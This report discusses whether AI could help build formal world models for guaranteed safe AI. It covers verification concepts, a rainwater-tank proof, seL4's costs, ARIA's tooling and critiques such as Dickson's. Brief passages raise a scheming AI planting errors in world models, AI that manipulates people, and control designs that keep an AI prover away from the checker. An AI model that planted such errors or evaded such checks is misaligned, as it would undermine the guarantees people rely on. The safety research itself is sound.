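# Whether AI Assistance Could Scale Formal World Models to Open-World Domains

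## What a formal world model is and when a domain is open

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers supply a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that an AI system will avoid specified harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined these approaches. It contrasts them with current practice, in which developers test a system, invite people to attack it and fix the failures they find, but cannot establish that no failures remain.

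GS AI extends formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Chip designers use it routinely, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists applications to ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every such proof is about a mathematical description of a system, and applies to the real system only as far as the description is accurate. Engineers have good descriptions of circuits, but nobody has a comparable description of a city, an ecosystem or an economy, and researchers disagree about whether AI could help produce one.

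### The three components

A GS AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The formal world model is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to the system's actions, precise enough to support proofs. The safety specification defines mathematically, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

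Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more formal version. An AI system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It can return more than one distribution because its makers may not know which is right. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number is in a permissible range, such as a probability of serious accident below one in a million.

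Some safety claims need no world model. The claim that a chatbot never prints a string of sixteen digits, for example, concerns only the program and its text. Whether the chatbot's advice ever injures someone, however, depends on who reads it, what that person does and what happens afterwards, which cannot be determined from the text alone. A proof about outcomes therefore needs a description of the steps between the output and the outcome, and this description is the world model.

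Older work in verification already used models of a system's environment. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing starts from the traditional formula M ⊨ P, meaning that a system M satisfies a property P, and extends it to E, M ⊨ P, where E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. For a device driver (the code that runs a printer or a disk), E might be a model of the operating system. GS AI keeps the formula but requires E to cover much more. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition states that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification.

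### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which predicts what will happen without showing why.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which state what influences what and how strongly. Developers can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
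- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena together with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics, which means roughly that they drop detail without ruling out anything physics allows.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

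There is no model at Level 0, the bottom of the scale, because nobody has written the assumptions down, and none at Level 5, the top, because the proof needs no assumptions. Few claims about outcomes could reach Level 5, since almost any output would lead to disaster in some imaginable world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect developers to mix levels, perhaps using Level 5 for a system's sensors and a lower level for its interactions with people.

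The ranking does not measure how hard each level is to reach. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, in settings where they know or control the operating conditions, and the paper places this manual approach at Level 4 or 5. For systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, the authors concede that a fully manual model may be impossible. Machine learning or some other automatic method would then have to produce it. They describe one route in which language models write probabilistic programs (code that includes random choices), which could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees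 as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

In machine learning, a "world model" is usually a learned predictor that an agent uses for planning. In GS AI, it is the model the verifier checks the agent against, and it can be quite separate from whatever the agent has learned. Some researchers want to join the two. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn models which are both predictive and open to formal analysis, though it presents this as a research vision, not a finished method.

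### The vocabulary of proof

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a widely used one, a mathematician can state that there are infinitely many primes and work on the proof until the software accepts it. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks each step. If an AI system produced a million-line proof by a method nobody understood, the kernel would still accept it only if every line followed. The online guide *What is the kernel?* traces this design to the "de Bruijn criterion", which allows the search for a proof to be arbitrarily complicated provided that the result is in a small, simple language. *Type Checking in Lean 4* states explicitly that the search programs do not need to be trusted.

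A proof of this kind is a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a difficult sudoku. According to Platzer, the trusted core of KeYmaera X, a prover for machines that combine software with physical motion, is under 2,000 lines of code. A small core can still contain errors. Carneiro (2025) reports in *Lean4Lean* that work on verifying Lean's checker has already uncovered one soundness bug, since fixed.

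Autoformalization is machine translation of informal statements or proofs into a formal language. For example, "the tank never overflows" might become "*h*(*t*) ≤ 3 at every time *t*". The translation is faithful if it means the same thing as the original. "*h*(*t*) ≤ 3 at the end of every hour" would be unfaithful, because the tank could overflow at twenty past, but the kernel would still accept a valid proof of it. The Lean manual describes a partial safeguard for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes that theorem and no other, but the person still has to make sure the theorem is faithful.

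A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A checker that rejected every proof would be sound but incomplete. Unsoundness is the more serious failing for safety, because an unsound system may issue a false guarantee, while an incomplete one only fails to give some true ones.

Nondeterminism means allowing a set of possible behaviors without giving them probabilities, so that a proof must cover all of them. A model of a road can let the car ahead brake or accelerate at any moment, because, as Platzer observes, it is hard to know what that car will do. His logic writes [α]P for "P holds after every run of α", and α ∪ β for a free choice between α and β. One of its rules is

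[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P.

A choice is safe exactly when both options are safe, however likely each one is, so a behavior that occurs once in a century counts as much as one that occurs daily. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because a model of people that is both accurate and readable seems infeasible to them.

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A railway engineer might model a train's brakes as performing anywhere between their worst and best recorded values, including combinations that never occur. Anything proved about all of the model's behaviors also holds for the real system. The drawback is false alarms, in which the verifier reports an accident that could not happen.

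### A tank, a valve and a storm

Consider a rainwater tank 3 m high with a base of 2 square meters. A pipe from a roof feeds it through an inlet valve. When the water reaches 2.5 m, a controller signals the valve to close, and closing takes 10 seconds. The safety specification is that the water level never exceeds 3 m.

This is a small hybrid system, which *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) defines as a discrete program with an analog environment. While the valve is open, the water level *h* rises at the rate *q*/2, where *q* is the inflow in cubic meters per second. The model is nondeterministic because it allows *q* to take any value between 0 and 0.02 and to change at any moment. It also treats the valve as fully open until the 10 seconds are up, although a real valve narrows as it closes, and it assumes that nobody draws water off. These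 two simplifications can only make the modeled level higher than the real one, so they are sound overapproximations.

The proof starts from the fact that the level is at most 2.5 m before the controller gives the command. During the next 10 seconds, at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 cubic meters enters, which raises the level by at most 0.1 m over a base of 2 square meters. Nothing enters after that, so the level never exceeds 2.6 m, which is well below the rim.

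Then a storm brings 0.12 cubic meters of water a second. While the valve closes, 1.2 cubic meters arrives, enough to raise the level by 0.6 m to 3.1 m. The tank is only 3 m high, so water reaches the rim after a little over 8 seconds, and about 200 liters spills before the valve shuts.

The proof is still correct after the storm. It showed that the level never exceeds 3 m if the inflow never exceeds 0.02 cubic meters a second. During the storm, the inflow exceeded that bound. The bound is a claim about the world that the proof assumed. The difference between what a model allows and what the real environment can do is the model gap, which here is 0.10 cubic meters a second.

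More algebra would not have closed the gap, because algebra can give the right closing command for any inflow bound but cannot show which bound is correct. For an inflow bound *b* and a closing command at level *s*, the tank is safe when *s* + 5*b* ≤ 3. A command at 2.5 m therefore keeps the tank safe for any inflow up to 0.10, and a command at 2.4 m would have kept it safe in this storm. To be safe against an inflow of 0.6, an engineer would need *s* = 0, and the valve would never open. This is a vacuous guarantee, which is true but useless because the model is so cautious that it rules out every useful action.

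Water tanks are a stock example in this literature, but in the usual version the controller chooses the flow. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014), the controller enforces a bound on the flow through a test that allows only flows small enough not to overfill the tank before the next decision. In the rainwater tank, the weather sets the flow. The mathematics barely changes, but someone has to find out how much flow the weather can produce.

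### Three separate jobs

The example involves three kinds of work, which later disputes tend to run together.

One job is proving that a model meets its specification. The proof for the tank took a paragraph. For complex machines it can take a team, because the arithmetic grows very quickly with the number of variables and, as Mitsch and colleagues report, automatic methods often get stuck without human guidance. Mistakes in proofs are the easiest to catch, since the kernel rejects them.

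Another is writing the model. Somebody had to decide that level, inflow and closing time matter and that evaporation does not. If that person had overlooked a second pipe, the proof would still have been valid and the kernel would have accepted it, but it would not have applied to the real tank. Platzer jokes that renaming a verified file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx makes no car safer. His bouncing-ball model is also inaccurate for real balls, because the proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground.

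Someone must still check that the model's assumptions hold. The figure of 0.02 must come from rainfall records, the area of the roof, the width of the pipe or a test with a bucket and a stopwatch. Engineers have long distinguished this work from proof. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses "verification" for checking whether a property follows under stated conditions, and "validation" for checking whether experiment preserves those conditions. Doubt about the assumptions also weakens the guarantee. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The evidence for ε has to come from outside the proof. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, the probability that the property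 holds is about 37 percent.

Some of this checking can wait until the system is running. A runtime monitor compares observations with the model and switches to a safe backup when they disagree. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that generates such monitors along with proofs that they are correct. On the tank, a monitor using a flow meter could start closing the valve as soon as the inflow passed 0.02, which would prevent the spill if the storm began with the tank half empty. If the storm began just as the water reached 2.5 m, the monitor would not help because the valve would already be closing.

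### What makes a domain open

An open-world domain is a setting whose relevant objects, causes and actors cannot all be listed in advance. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) contrast a device driver with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. The device driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface. Someone verifying the device driver may not know what the environment will do, but knows how it can act and can allow for every possibility. For the car, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that need modeling. Even if someone did, they add, allowing every behavior would probably produce too many false alarms for the verification to be useful.

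Openness is therefore different from ordinary uncertainty. The rainwater tank is uncertain but closed, because inflow is a listed variable and only its size is unknown. The domain starts to become open when a neighbor might redirect a gutter into the tank, a child might leave a hose running into it, or something might happen that nobody has thought of. Nondeterminism can represent unknown values only for variables on the list. A modeler can sometimes include missing sources by using a coarser variable, such as "total water entering from any source", which covers the hose and the gutter without naming them. But this variable also needs a bound, and a rainfall record is no longer enough to provide one.

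How open a domain is also depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a world model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the claim at issue, so the same hospital could be nearly closed for a claim about the voltage in an infusion pump and very open for a claim about patients' recovery. Their list of applications covers much of this range. For translating code between programming languages, the world model consists of constraints on a program's inputs and assumptions about attackers. The list also includes medical diagnosis, which would need a model of the human body and its surroundings, and stabilizing the climate.

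One competent engineer can write the model for the tank, check the assumptions and do the proofs in an afternoon, but no team has done all three for a hospital or a city. The question for this report is which of these jobs AI can do.

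## The case that labor is the bottleneck and AI can supply it

The most optimistic view is that AI can do nearly all of the proving and much of the modeling. Its proponents think formal models of complicated systems are rare mainly because few people can write and verify them. They point first to how much labor formal work has taken so far.

### What it cost to verify seL4

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, has 200,000 lines for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C.

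The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, and the abstract specification about four person-months. Most of the proof effort went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that have to stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. New features therefore took a lot of work to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to design and write, and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

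Verification found 144 defects in the kernel's code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had turned up before verification began in earnest. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take less work. They estimated that it would need 8 person-years, including the proof, which is twice the standard estimate for building one without a proof.

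Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call seL4 the product of "gargantuan effort" and argue that AI must build such systems quickly and in large numbers for proof to protect anyone from advanced AI. The figures support them on proof, since seL4's proof took about 60 times as much labor as its abstract specification.

These examples are weaker evidence about modeling. Klein and colleagues needed very little knowledge of the world outside the kernel. They let user programs do anything, and they assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware worked correctly. They could allow any program behavior because a kernel, like a device driver, has a well-defined interface, which a hospital lacks.

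### The argument and its premises

The labor argument extends the lesson of seL4 from proofs to world models. Its parts are spread over several works, but together they come to this:

1. Existing science already describes many important systems well enough to support useful guarantees.
2. Turning that science into formal models and proofs is skilled labor, and few people can do it.
3. AI can do most of this labor.
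4. Checking the result is far cheaper than finding it, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.

If all four are true, the shortage of formal world models is temporary and should ease as AI improves.

### Whether science already knows enough

Tegmark and Omohundro make the broadest claim about existing knowledge when they say that people can precisely model the behavior of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. They correctly point out that standard set theory can encode physics, engineering and economics, but it can encode false theories of the economy just as easily.

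David "davidad" Dalrymple makes a more careful claim in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). His "scientific sufficiency hypothesis" is that developers could train an infra-Bayesian world model, which would only describe and predict, and that it could capture the important dynamics well enough to bring what he calls the "acute risk period" to an end. The hypothesis also requires that a group of people fully understand the model, in the sense in which people understand existing science. An infra-Bayesian model works with sets of probability distributions, so it can give a range where the evidence does not support a single number. The "acute risk period" is roughly the time in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and nobody has yet secured the world against it.

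Despite its name, the hypothesis allows for knowledge that scientists do not yet have. Developers would train the model on data, and the training could add such knowledge, provided that people could then understand it. The hypothesis also covers only the dynamics that matter for one purpose. Dalrymple himself called it "more speculative" than the existing successes of learned world models. His example was MuZero, a game-playing system that learns a model and plans with it, though its developers did not train the model to be readable. He still thought the hypothesis much more plausible than the rival hope of extracting hidden knowledge from a system trained end to end. In 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated.

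Confidence is better justified in physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that the unsolved problem of quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The main obstacle they see to building a model up from physical law is the immense computation needed to produce and verify it, rather than a lack of knowledge.

Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, makes a narrower claim in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She thinks Guaranteed Safe AI suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she excludes chatbots. She adds that there are more such domains than people might think. One of her examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part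 to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers used three extra springs instead of the full physics of rubber, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. They still had to fit the simulation to measurements of real play, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the spring model can deviate from real contact.

### Why proponents expect AI to do the work

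Dalrymple and colleagues say guarantees are expensive because they require "highly specialised cognitive labour", and they expect AI to automate much of it at close to expert level. Ammann makes a similar argument about models and specifications. She acknowledges that people would have to produce them much faster than they ever have, but argues that AI progress is likely to solve much of the problem. Programming assistants already help people write ordinary code, and she considers an assistant for mathematical modeling a small further step.

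Progress since then has strengthened the analogy. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. AI systems have also become much better at proving theorems. But a rewritten program is easier to judge than a model of a domain, because developers can compare it with the old program, while someone modeling a city can compare the model only with the city itself.

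Critics object that any AI good enough to write world models would already be dangerous, so its help would come too late. Ammann replies that the work requires the same kind of abilities as today's coding assistants have. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, worry that only an AI at or above human level could turn everything it has learned into readable code, and that some researchers would consider that too late. They suggest instead that a second AI take apart the first one's neural network and translate what it finds.

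Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different safeguard for proof, which is to use an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world and has few means of affecting it. This design is sensible for an AI that writes proofs, but it cannot work for one that writes world models, because that AI has to know about the outside world to describe it.

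The lack of a working example also counts against the argument. In a comment on Ammann's reply, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper that defined GS AI was less than a year old and its backers had not promised major projects by then.

### Why finding is harder than checking

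The claim that nobody needs to trust the AI rests on the fact that a proof can be checked without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. To show that checking is much easier, Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length.

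Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why AI should be good at searching for proofs. If a proof has 2*n* binary symbols, there are 2²ⁿ candidates. If a prover can guess a useful halfway point, it only has to find two proofs of length *n*, which leaves 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. For *n* = 20, the number falls from about a trillion to about two million. The hard part is guessing the halfway point. Programmers do this informally whenever they explain why their code works, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to learn the same skill.

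They therefore allow AI to write the program and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification.

A program can confirm that a world model is consistent and that a proof about it is valid, but not that the model includes everything that matters. The premise that checking takes little work is therefore well supported for proofs but unsupported for world models, and proponents rely on human experts to look for omissions.

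### The modeling assistant, step by step

In the workflow that proponents describe, AI systems make drafts and people approve them. The rainwater tank is simple enough to show each stage.

An engineer first describes the tank in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a probabilistic program. The program might pick a storm's intensity at random, use the roof's area to convert it into an inflow, and compute the water level second by second. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable by default if the language model learned from human-written code. In an earlier plan, Dalrymple hoped that such AI "modellers" would reduce people's work to something like reviewing code and giving feedback in plain language.

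The program needs figures for storms. Ammann suggests that AI systems search the scientific literature for hypotheses and then weigh them against data, an idea she takes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a theory *T* in the light of data *D*:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) P(*T*).

Bayes' rule gives more weight to theories that were plausible beforehand and made the data likely. The verifier can then consider several theories of rainfall, not just the most popular one. Exact calculation is usually intractable, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate it and improve with more computation. The rule distributes weight only among the theories it is given, so if they all treat the roof as the only source of water, no amount of computation will give weight to the possibility that water also comes from the neighbor's gutter.

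The assistant next looks for mistakes by generating behavior that the model allows but a person would find surprising. Suppose it produces a run in which the tank stays full through a dry summer while the family waters the garden. The engineer would notice that the model has no tap. This method works for omissions that make the model's behavior look odd, but it would not reveal the neighbor's gutter, because the tank looks normal without that extra water.

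Once people accept the model, AI searches for a certificate. For the tank, let *r* be the number of seconds until the valve finishes closing, and let

*B* = *h* + 0.01*r*.

While the valve closes, the level *h* rises by at most 0.01 m a second, and 0.01*r* falls by exactly 0.01 a second, so *B* cannot increase. When the controller gives the command, *B* is at most 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6. Since *h* is never greater than *B*, the water never rises above 2.6 m. Somebody had to come up with *B*, but checking it takes one subtraction. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, people may be unable to write such a function by hand. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes training a second neural network to serve as this function and using a small trusted program to check it.

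Human experts audit the model throughout. Ammann does not want AI to take over the modeling completely, because the AI's errors, including any that a scheming AI had planted, would then carry over into the guarantee. She wants experts to write the models with help from narrow AI systems that are fluent in the modeling language, and she wants people to be able to audit the models in full.

This restriction makes the workflow safer but limits how much labor it can save. Davidad thought large-scale review was realistic, citing Google's code, where he said at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines. He also warned that reading a language model's explanation of a formal text is no substitute for understanding the text itself. If he is right, the work can go only as fast as experts can read and understand the models.

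### ARIA's tools

Safeguarded AI, a program of the British research funder Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has the most developed version of this workflow. Ammann directs the program, which runs until the end of 2027. The part on tools in her May 2026 thesis covers four areas of work.

- Theory. Engineers describe physical motion with differential equations, chance with Markov processes and concurrent events with Petri nets, and a real system may need all of them. ARIA wants one mathematical framework in which people can combine such languages. It should handle ordinary probabilities as well as cases where nobody can assign a probability. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases rest.
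- Infrastructure. Existing proof software serves people who write text files. ARIA wants a database of models, specifications and proofs that many AI agents can use in parallel. An agent could add a theorem only together with a proof that the checker accepts, and other agents could then rely on it. The database would also keep failed attempts and counterexamples for later searches.
- Human-AI interaction. These tools would help people write models, state what they want and find hidden assumptions. Ammann gives the reason in her remark that, as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The aim is for a small human team to direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents.
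- Social and institutional questions. Somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not some other one.

Ammann lists how much AI can help people as an open question, because the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. This qualifies the premise that nobody needs to trust those systems. The database can reject a bad proof from any agent, but an agent that helps an expert look for hidden assumptions has to be competent and honest.

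Her aims also vary with the domain. For energy, transport and medical devices, she hopes for quantitative guarantees. For climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, she wants models that are easier to combine and audit, and writes that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A model of an epidemic can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about how the disease spreads. So for some of the most open domains, the current plan does not include the kind of guarantee that AI labor was supposed to make possible.

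### Whether dangerous AI would prove that the world can be modeled

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which requires predicting the world well. They conclude that either sufficiently accurate world models are possible, or this kind of danger is smaller than people fear.

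One objection is that reliable success does not require a model that anyone could write down. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without predicting the weather. A capable agent can work in a similar way. An intruder in a computer network can try one route, find it blocked and try another, without a model of the network. The intruder's success shows that the network gave useful feedback, but a defender might still have been unable to predict the route.

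A verifier also needs to know more about the world than an agent does, because it has to cover every effect that matters for safety, including the effects of plans that rely on poorly understood parts of the world. An agent only has to find one plan that works, and it can choose one whose steps are easy to predict.

Even if the agent has an accurate model, people may not be able to use it. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann explains that the world model in GS AI is best thought of as separate from the AI system, so somebody would have to extract the agent's knowledge and put it in a readable form. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and readable. If they are right, an AI that reliably manipulated people would prove only that a black-box model (Level 1) exists.

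Proponents have two partial answers. One is that a model can be much simpler than the skill it supports. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy for playing it well, although they call it an empirical question whether this holds in any given domain. Chess is a favorable case because people invented the rules and know all of them. The thermostat is the opposite case, because its one-line policy is simpler than a model of the weather.

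*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* gives the other answer, arguing that people already break their knowledge into readable parts. They think of a body as organs, tissues and cells, and of an economy as actors and forces. This is good evidence that some knowledge of complex systems can be written down, but weaker evidence that the written part is enough for a guarantee, since doctors and economists who share these concepts still make poor predictions.

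The argument from danger is therefore sound only in a weak form. If a planner were reliable and dangerous, the world would have to be predictable enough for its plans to work. But experts might still be unable to obtain a model they could read, or to obtain one before the planner became a threat.

### Whether every safety method makes the same assumptions

A simpler defense is that all safety methods depend on beliefs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. Its developers might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles, but they would be assuming that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. People may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A world model would have to contain an explicit assumption about how other drivers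 behave, which a regulator could dispute and a runtime monitor could check.

This is an advantage, but only for the assumptions that somebody thought to write down. The bound on inflow is explicit in the rainwater model, but the assumption that nothing else matters is as hidden as it would be in a test.

Testing even has an advantage here, because a car on a real road encounters whatever is there, including things no engineer has listed. All methods make assumptions, but a proof about an open domain may need far more of them than a modest claim based on tests. Ammann says only that it is not immediately clear that GS AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

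Tegmark and Omohundro think that proof of safety is necessary, whatever assumptions it rests on. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely. In an open domain, the proof may be missing only because the axioms omit a fact that makes an accident impossible, and the remedy is to discover that fact.

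The history of bridges, which proponents like to cite, also suggests that labor is not always the bottleneck. By Dalrymple and colleagues' figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while the modern rate is below 0.4 percent per decade. Ammann's example of a modern guarantee is that a bridge is extremely unlikely to collapse as long as nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. Stating such assumptions certainly helped, but Dalrymple and colleagues credit the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, which the engineers of the 1870s could not have gained by hiring more people to apply the theory they had.

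## The case that knowledge of the world is the bottleneck

Skeptics think nobody has written a formal world model of a hospital or a city because nobody knows enough to write one, and that a faster modeler would not know enough either. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann named an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's essay is the more complete of the two.

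### Dickson's argument

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have ruined. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk of failure, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent. These figures average over decades of very different spacecraft, so a few recent missions would not change them much, but they are a poor guide to any one modern lander.

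He makes the same point about self-driving cars. Developers verify properties of the software's internal models, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Dickson next argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that verification could keep the risk from a synthesized DNA or RNA sequence below a conservative bound. Dickson answers that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, for years of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human cell.

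That result is now four years old, but its age hardly matters because the gap is so large. Simulating 36 trillion human cells for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work as simulating one minimal cell for 20 minutes, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one. If simulations had become a thousand times more powerful since 2022, a factor of 10¹⁵ would remain.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that anyone needs such a simulation. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed to work out automatically which sequences are harmful. In their scheme, a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably refuse everything else. Proving that the machine obeys the list doesn't require simulating a cell. But the board still has to know which sequences are safe, and researchers often want sequences that nobody has made before.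 The machine would refuse any whose safety the board couldn't establish.

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a fragment of human brain about one millionth the size of the whole. The map took several years and 1.4 petabytes of storage, and people had to correct it by hand. A whole brain at the same resolution would take 1.4 million petabytes. As with the cell, two years of progress would not change the conclusion. But few safety claims need such a map. It matters mainly for claims about what happens in people's minds, such as a guarantee that a chatbot never misinforms anyone. A safety claim about a car depends instead on facts like how fast pedestrians can step into the road, which an observer can measure from the pavement.

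Dickson also doubts that a buyer could tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous inspection.

He accepts that AI will help with proving theorems but argues that the difficulty lies earlier, in the modeling and the data. In 2024, he saw no sign that AI was about to make a large difference to either.

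### How much certainty the argument assumes

Dickson writes that most advocates expect proofs that "can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Some readers objected that the 2024 paper does not require such certainty. Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment that a safety specification can itself contain a probability, so that developers aim to bound the chance of failure. Martinez Suñe is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition requires only a number in a permissible range. Dickson's description fits Tegmark much better, since his talk *Provably Safe AI* calls for proof in the strong sense of harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics".

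Dickson replied that the distinction matters little for the worst threats. A DNA synthesizer that produces a dangerous pathogen one percent of the time is too unsafe to be useful, because one failure is enough to cause the harm and some people would be trying to cause it. He added that a guarantee with 50 percent confidence would probably need a model almost as detailed as a nearly certain guarantee would.

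This last claim is doubtful for accidents. Insurers predict next year's car crashes fairly well without a model of any particular driver. But their statistics wouldn't help against someone trying to cause a crash, because that person picks the conditions. Omohundro makes the same distinction between chance events, which ordinary probability can handle, and events that an adversary can influence. A probabilistic guarantee therefore needs much less knowledge than an absolute one when the danger is accidental, but not when it is deliberate.

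Showing that a failure is very unlikely also takes a lot of evidence. If a system runs *n* times without failing, and the runs are independent and under the same conditions, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. A world model can reduce this number by combining the known failure rates of separate parts, but only if somebody knows those rates and whether the parts fail independently. Missing knowledge is therefore still a problem, though a milder one, even when certainty isn't required.

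### Whether the physics of everyday life is complete

Dickson writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers everything in ordinary human experience. These theories apply at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10. The unsolved problems concern conditions like those in black holes and the early universe, which Omohundro thinks AI safety can ignore for now.

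A critic in the same discussion answered that nobody can calculate what this theory predicts for most everyday things. Engineers use one set of approximations for optical fibers, another for friction and another for semiconductors. They fit these to measurements and overbuild to cover effects they cannot model. The critic argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen an experiment on water could not predict how it freezes under high pressure, where it forms exotic solids such as ice VII.

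One of Omohundro's defenders, who had worked on molecular simulation, replied that a computer with unlimited power running the Standard Model would correctly predict water's freezing point. He conceded that real supercomputers seemed able to simulate only about two protons or neutrons from their quarks, while an oxygen nucleus has 16.

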